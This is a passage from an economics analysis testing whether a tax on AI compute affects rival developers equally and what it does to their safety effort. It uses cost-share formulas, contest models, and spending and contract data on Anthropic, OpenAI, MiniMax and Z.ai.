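Premise 1, that the tax is equal for all, fails if a foreign rival pays no tax. It can also fail among developers who pay the same rate on the same chips, because compute is only part of the cost of capability. The tax raises costs by a larger percentage for a developer that spends 80% of its budget on compute than for one that spends 60%.

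### The cost-share formula

Suppose a developer produces capability from compute, X, and everything else it pays for, L, which is mainly staff and data:

capability = X^a · L^(1 − a)

A developer that maximizes capability for its budget spends a fixed share a of that budget on compute, whatever the price of compute. A tax at rate τ divides the amount of compute this money buys by 1 + τ and does not change the other inputs. Capability falls by a factor of (1 + τ)^a, so the cost per unit of capability rises by the same factor.

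A 50 percent tax multiplies costs by 1.28 for a developer with a = 0.6 and by 1.38 for one with a = 0.8. If the two had even odds before the tax and each one's chance of winning is its share of total capability, the compute-heavy developer's chance drops to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.38), or about 48 percent. At this tax rate, the drop depends only on the difference between their values of a, and each 0.1 of difference moves even odds by about one percentage point. To raise both developers' costs by 28 percent, a government would have to tax the compute-heavy one at 36 percent and the other at 50.

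The formula assumes that developers can partly replace chips with people. If they can't replace any, the factor is 1 + aτ, which gives 1.30 and 1.40, and the odds are again about 48 percent.

In the Tullock race with a safety choice, the same tax changes the developers' chances of winning to 51.5 and 48.5 percent. The developer with the better chance raises its safety from 0.667 to 0.673, the other lowers its own to 0.660, and the probability of disaster stays at 33.3 percent. The effect is slightly larger if the compute-heavy developer is ahead, because the tax then makes the race closer. If that developer's costs were half its rival's before the tax, its chance of winning falls from 63 to 61 percent and the probability of disaster rises from 31.4 to 31.8 percent. Unequal cost shares therefore make the neutrality claim false in principle, but they hardly change the probability of disaster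 in this model.

### What AI companies spend on compute

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a breakdown of spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The shares below are ratios of its figures, and the cost increases come from putting those shares into the formula.

| | Compute's share of all costs | Cost increase from a 50% tax | Compute's share without serving customers | Cost increase from a 50% tax |
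|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 70% | 33% | 59% | 27% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 57% | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 62% | 28% | 60% | 28% |

The right-hand columns, which leave out compute used to serve customers, fit the race models better because that compute does not build capability. Anthropic looks the most exposed of the three developers when the calculation includes this compute, but as exposed as Z.ai without it. On either measure, the largest gap in the table shifts 50–50 odds by only about one percentage point.

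The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published for their stock market listings. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Its estimate of $6.8 billion for compute in 2025 was fairly close to the $7.3 billion Anthropic later gave.

Compute's share of OpenAI's costs is harder to estimate. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half of them paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of that money may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI has other suppliers. If compute's share were 0.5 for OpenAI and 0.7 for Anthropic, a 50 percent tax would change even odds between them to 52 percent for OpenAI and 48 percent for Anthropic.

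The share of a company's costs that goes to compute can also change quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue, operating loss and compute bill. These figures imply that compute made up about 71 percent of operating costs in the first half of 2025 and 53 percent a year later. The same 50 percent tax would have raised the company's costs by 33 percent in the first period and 24 percent in the second.

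Most of that drop came from growth in costs other than building models. Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing, which includes fees to the cloud companies that resell its products, rose 16-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Without those costs and the cost of serving customers, compute's share fell only from about 55 to 52 percent. Anyone who estimates a from a company's total costs should therefore check whether spending unrelated to building models grew.

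### Which compute the tax covers

Developers divide their compute differently between research and customers, according to estimates collected in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 62 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. These shares include free users and the company's own use of its models, so research alone could have taken less.

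The split between research and customer use matters because a developer can protect its research by serving fewer customers. If spending stays the same, a 50 percent tax reduces every 100 units of compute to about 67. A developer that used 50 of its 100 units for research can keep all 50 and still have 17 for customers. A developer that used 73 for research can't keep them all even if it drops every customer. The same tax could therefore slow the second developer's research but not the first's, though the first would lose sales.

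A tax on training alone could be even more uneven if it covered only the final run that produces a finished model. Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If the cost-share formula treats final runs as a separate input, a 50 percent tax on them would raise MiniMax's costs by 4.8 percent and Z.ai's by 3.1 percent. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12 percent and the two companies would be roughly equal. The tax would be small for every developer, and developers could reduce it further by calling part of a final run an experiment.

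### Chips that developers own and chips they rent

A tax on data centres' receipts raises the price of rented chips. It doesn't raise costs for a company that runs its own models on its own chips, unless the law assigns a price to that use. If such a tax raised rents by 10 percent, a renter with a = 0.6 would pay 5.9 percent more for capability. Its chance of winning an otherwise even race against an owner that paid no tax would fall from 50 to 48.6 percent.

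A receipts tax would tend to favour Google and Meta, which develop frontier models and own AI chips, over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

One tax rate can raise every developer's costs equally only if the event that triggers the tax also occurs when a company uses its own machines. A tax on electricity use meets this condition, because owned chips consume power just as rented ones do. A tax on chip purchases meets it for new chips, but a developer that bought chips before the tax began pays nothing on those.

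Even if a tax passes this test, the compute it applies to may be hard to measure. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A tax on AI compute alone would require knowing that division, which can be unclear. Faivre and Cen point out that search results generate data that can train AI models, so the electricity used to produce them might or might not count as AI-related.

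### Contracts signed before the tax

A developer that signed a long contract before the tax may keep the old price for years. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in compute deals, according to Tom's Hardware, and many are hard to leave. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion up to 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end its SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80 percent of at least $518 billion in planned spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

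The effect of a tax on such a developer depends on the contract's terms:

- If the contract fixes a price that includes taxes, the supplier bears the tax until the contract ends.
- If the supplier can pass on a tax on reserved capacity, the developer owes the extra money whatever it does. The tax then works like a flat fee, which doesn't change how much compute the developer uses.
- If the supplier can pass on a tax on use, such as one on electricity, each hour of computing costs the developer more, as the neutrality claim assumes.

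Suppose a contract fully shields one developer from the tax while its rival buys compute at market prices, and both have a = 0.6. The rival's costs rise by 28 percent, and the shielded developer's chance of winning an even race rises from 50 to 56 percent. When the developers also choose their safety levels, its chance rises to about 55 percent. It chooses a safety level of 0.69 and its rival chooses 0.65, whereas both chose 0.67 before the tax.

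Few developers are likely to have contracts that shield them completely from the tax. Anthropic buys short-term compute when its contracts don't cover demand, and usually pays more per unit for it. The contracts would protect most of its budget from the tax, but any extra compute would still cost the full taxed price.

To find out how unequally a proposed tax would raise developers' costs, an analyst would need the date, minimum payment, end date and tax clause of each large contract. Tom's Hardware's table of Anthropic's deals covers amounts, dates and the right to cancel, but not who would pay a new tax. The end dates matter because contracts that run into the 2030s could outlast the race.

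Power contracts can have a similar effect. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule under which large data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If a tax on electricity led an operator to use less, it would pay less tax, but its electricity bill would not fall much.

### Limits on money and limits on chips

An equal tax stays equal when developers have spending limits, as long as those limits are set in money. If the tax raises the price of compute from 1 to 1.5, a developer that can spend at most 10 can buy 6.7 units instead of 10. The change-of-units argument still applies because the developer's limit is 10 with or without the tax. The result fails if the tax leads only one developer to raise its limit.

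A limit on the number of chips has a different effect. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100 in Tullock's contest at a price of 1 per unit, and suppliers will sell B no more than 10 units, though B would like to buy more.

| | A buys | B buys | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 21.6 | 10 | 68% |
| 50% tax | 15.8 | 10 | 61% |

A cuts its purchases because of the tax. B still wants more than 10 units at the higher price, so it buys as many as before and gains seven percentage points. If suppliers rationed both developers tightly enough, the tax would not change either one's compute or cause any delay.

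A shortage of compute currently looks like a more important limit than money, at least for Anthropic. At the end of June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the rate of its third-quarter spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic reports in its filing that its customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. Smaller developers may be limited more by money. In the periods that Epoch AI covers, MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai more than eleven times.

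An analyst can tell whether money or chip supply limits a developer by asking whether it could buy more compute at the going price if it had more money. If it would only join a queue, the limit is chip supply.

### Developers outside the tax's reach

In the race with a safety choice, if only one developer pays a 50 percent compute tax, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 42 percent when compute is its only cost, and to 45 percent when compute is 60 percent of its costs. The cost-share formula therefore reduces the disadvantage of being the only developer taxed, but does not remove it.

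A tax may miss a developer that is foreign or that moves its computing elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to seek out the places with the lowest taxes, including abroad. Tax rates can also differ within one country. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and a developer with most of its chips in Virginia would pay more than one with chips in Texas. The check should therefore compare where each developer's chips are with where the tax applies, since the location of a company's head office may be a poor guide to either.

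### The shortage of 2026 as a natural experiment

A compute price rise that affected all developers at once would be the closest thing to an equal tax. In Tullock's contest model, a 50 percent rise would lead each developer to buy a third less compute, while spending the same amount of money and taking the same precautions as before.

The compute shortage of 2026 comes closest. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

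Developers responded by spending far more. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times the figure a year earlier, according to Gan. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would have bought less compute in mid-2026 than a year earlier only if the price had more than quadrupled. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its total costs in 2025.

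This is weak evidence about a tax, because the shortage arose when compute became more valuable, while a tax raises the price without making compute more useful. Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A developer whose sales per dollar of compute had risen fivefold would buy more even at a price 50 percent higher. Axios also reports that the cost of a given amount of computing has been falling steeply as chips and software improve, so the shortage may not have raised the average price developers paid.

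Memory chips are another possible source of a common shock. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 52 percent of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 and 63 percent in its estimate of May 2026. If the cost of the other components had not changed, memory would have cost 57 percent more per chip, and all the components together 30 percent more. But newer AI chips carry more memory, so part of the increase paid for better performance. Component costs are only part of a chip's price, and any increase would have reached developers with long contracts late or not at all.

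The evidence on how AI's customers respond to prices is better. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1 percent rise in the price of tokens reduces purchases by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If the figure were 1.1 percent, a 50 percent price rise would cut purchases by 36 percent and spending by 4 percent. Those falls are close to what Tullock's contest predicts for developers, but customers buying tokens are not competing for a single prize, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

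There is much less evidence on safety effort. Anthropic's 6 percent safety share covers a single week and rests on best-effort labels, so it can't show a change over time. Anthropic says in its filing that it plans and assesses its compute as a whole, not by type of work, so an earlier figure would be hard to reconstruct. It also reports delays to releases and to the training of a powerful model, but attributes them to safety and security, not the cost of chips.

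Job advertisements might offer a longer record. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings by Anthropic and OpenAI, which a researcher could use to calculate the share for safety work before and after a price rise. This would measure hiring plans, not the precautions themselves, and it would leave out developers such as Google that own their chips.

None of these records shows whether safety effort changes when the price of compute rises. The neutrality claim's central prediction, that developers take the same precautions when compute becomes equally more expensive for all of them, is therefore untested.
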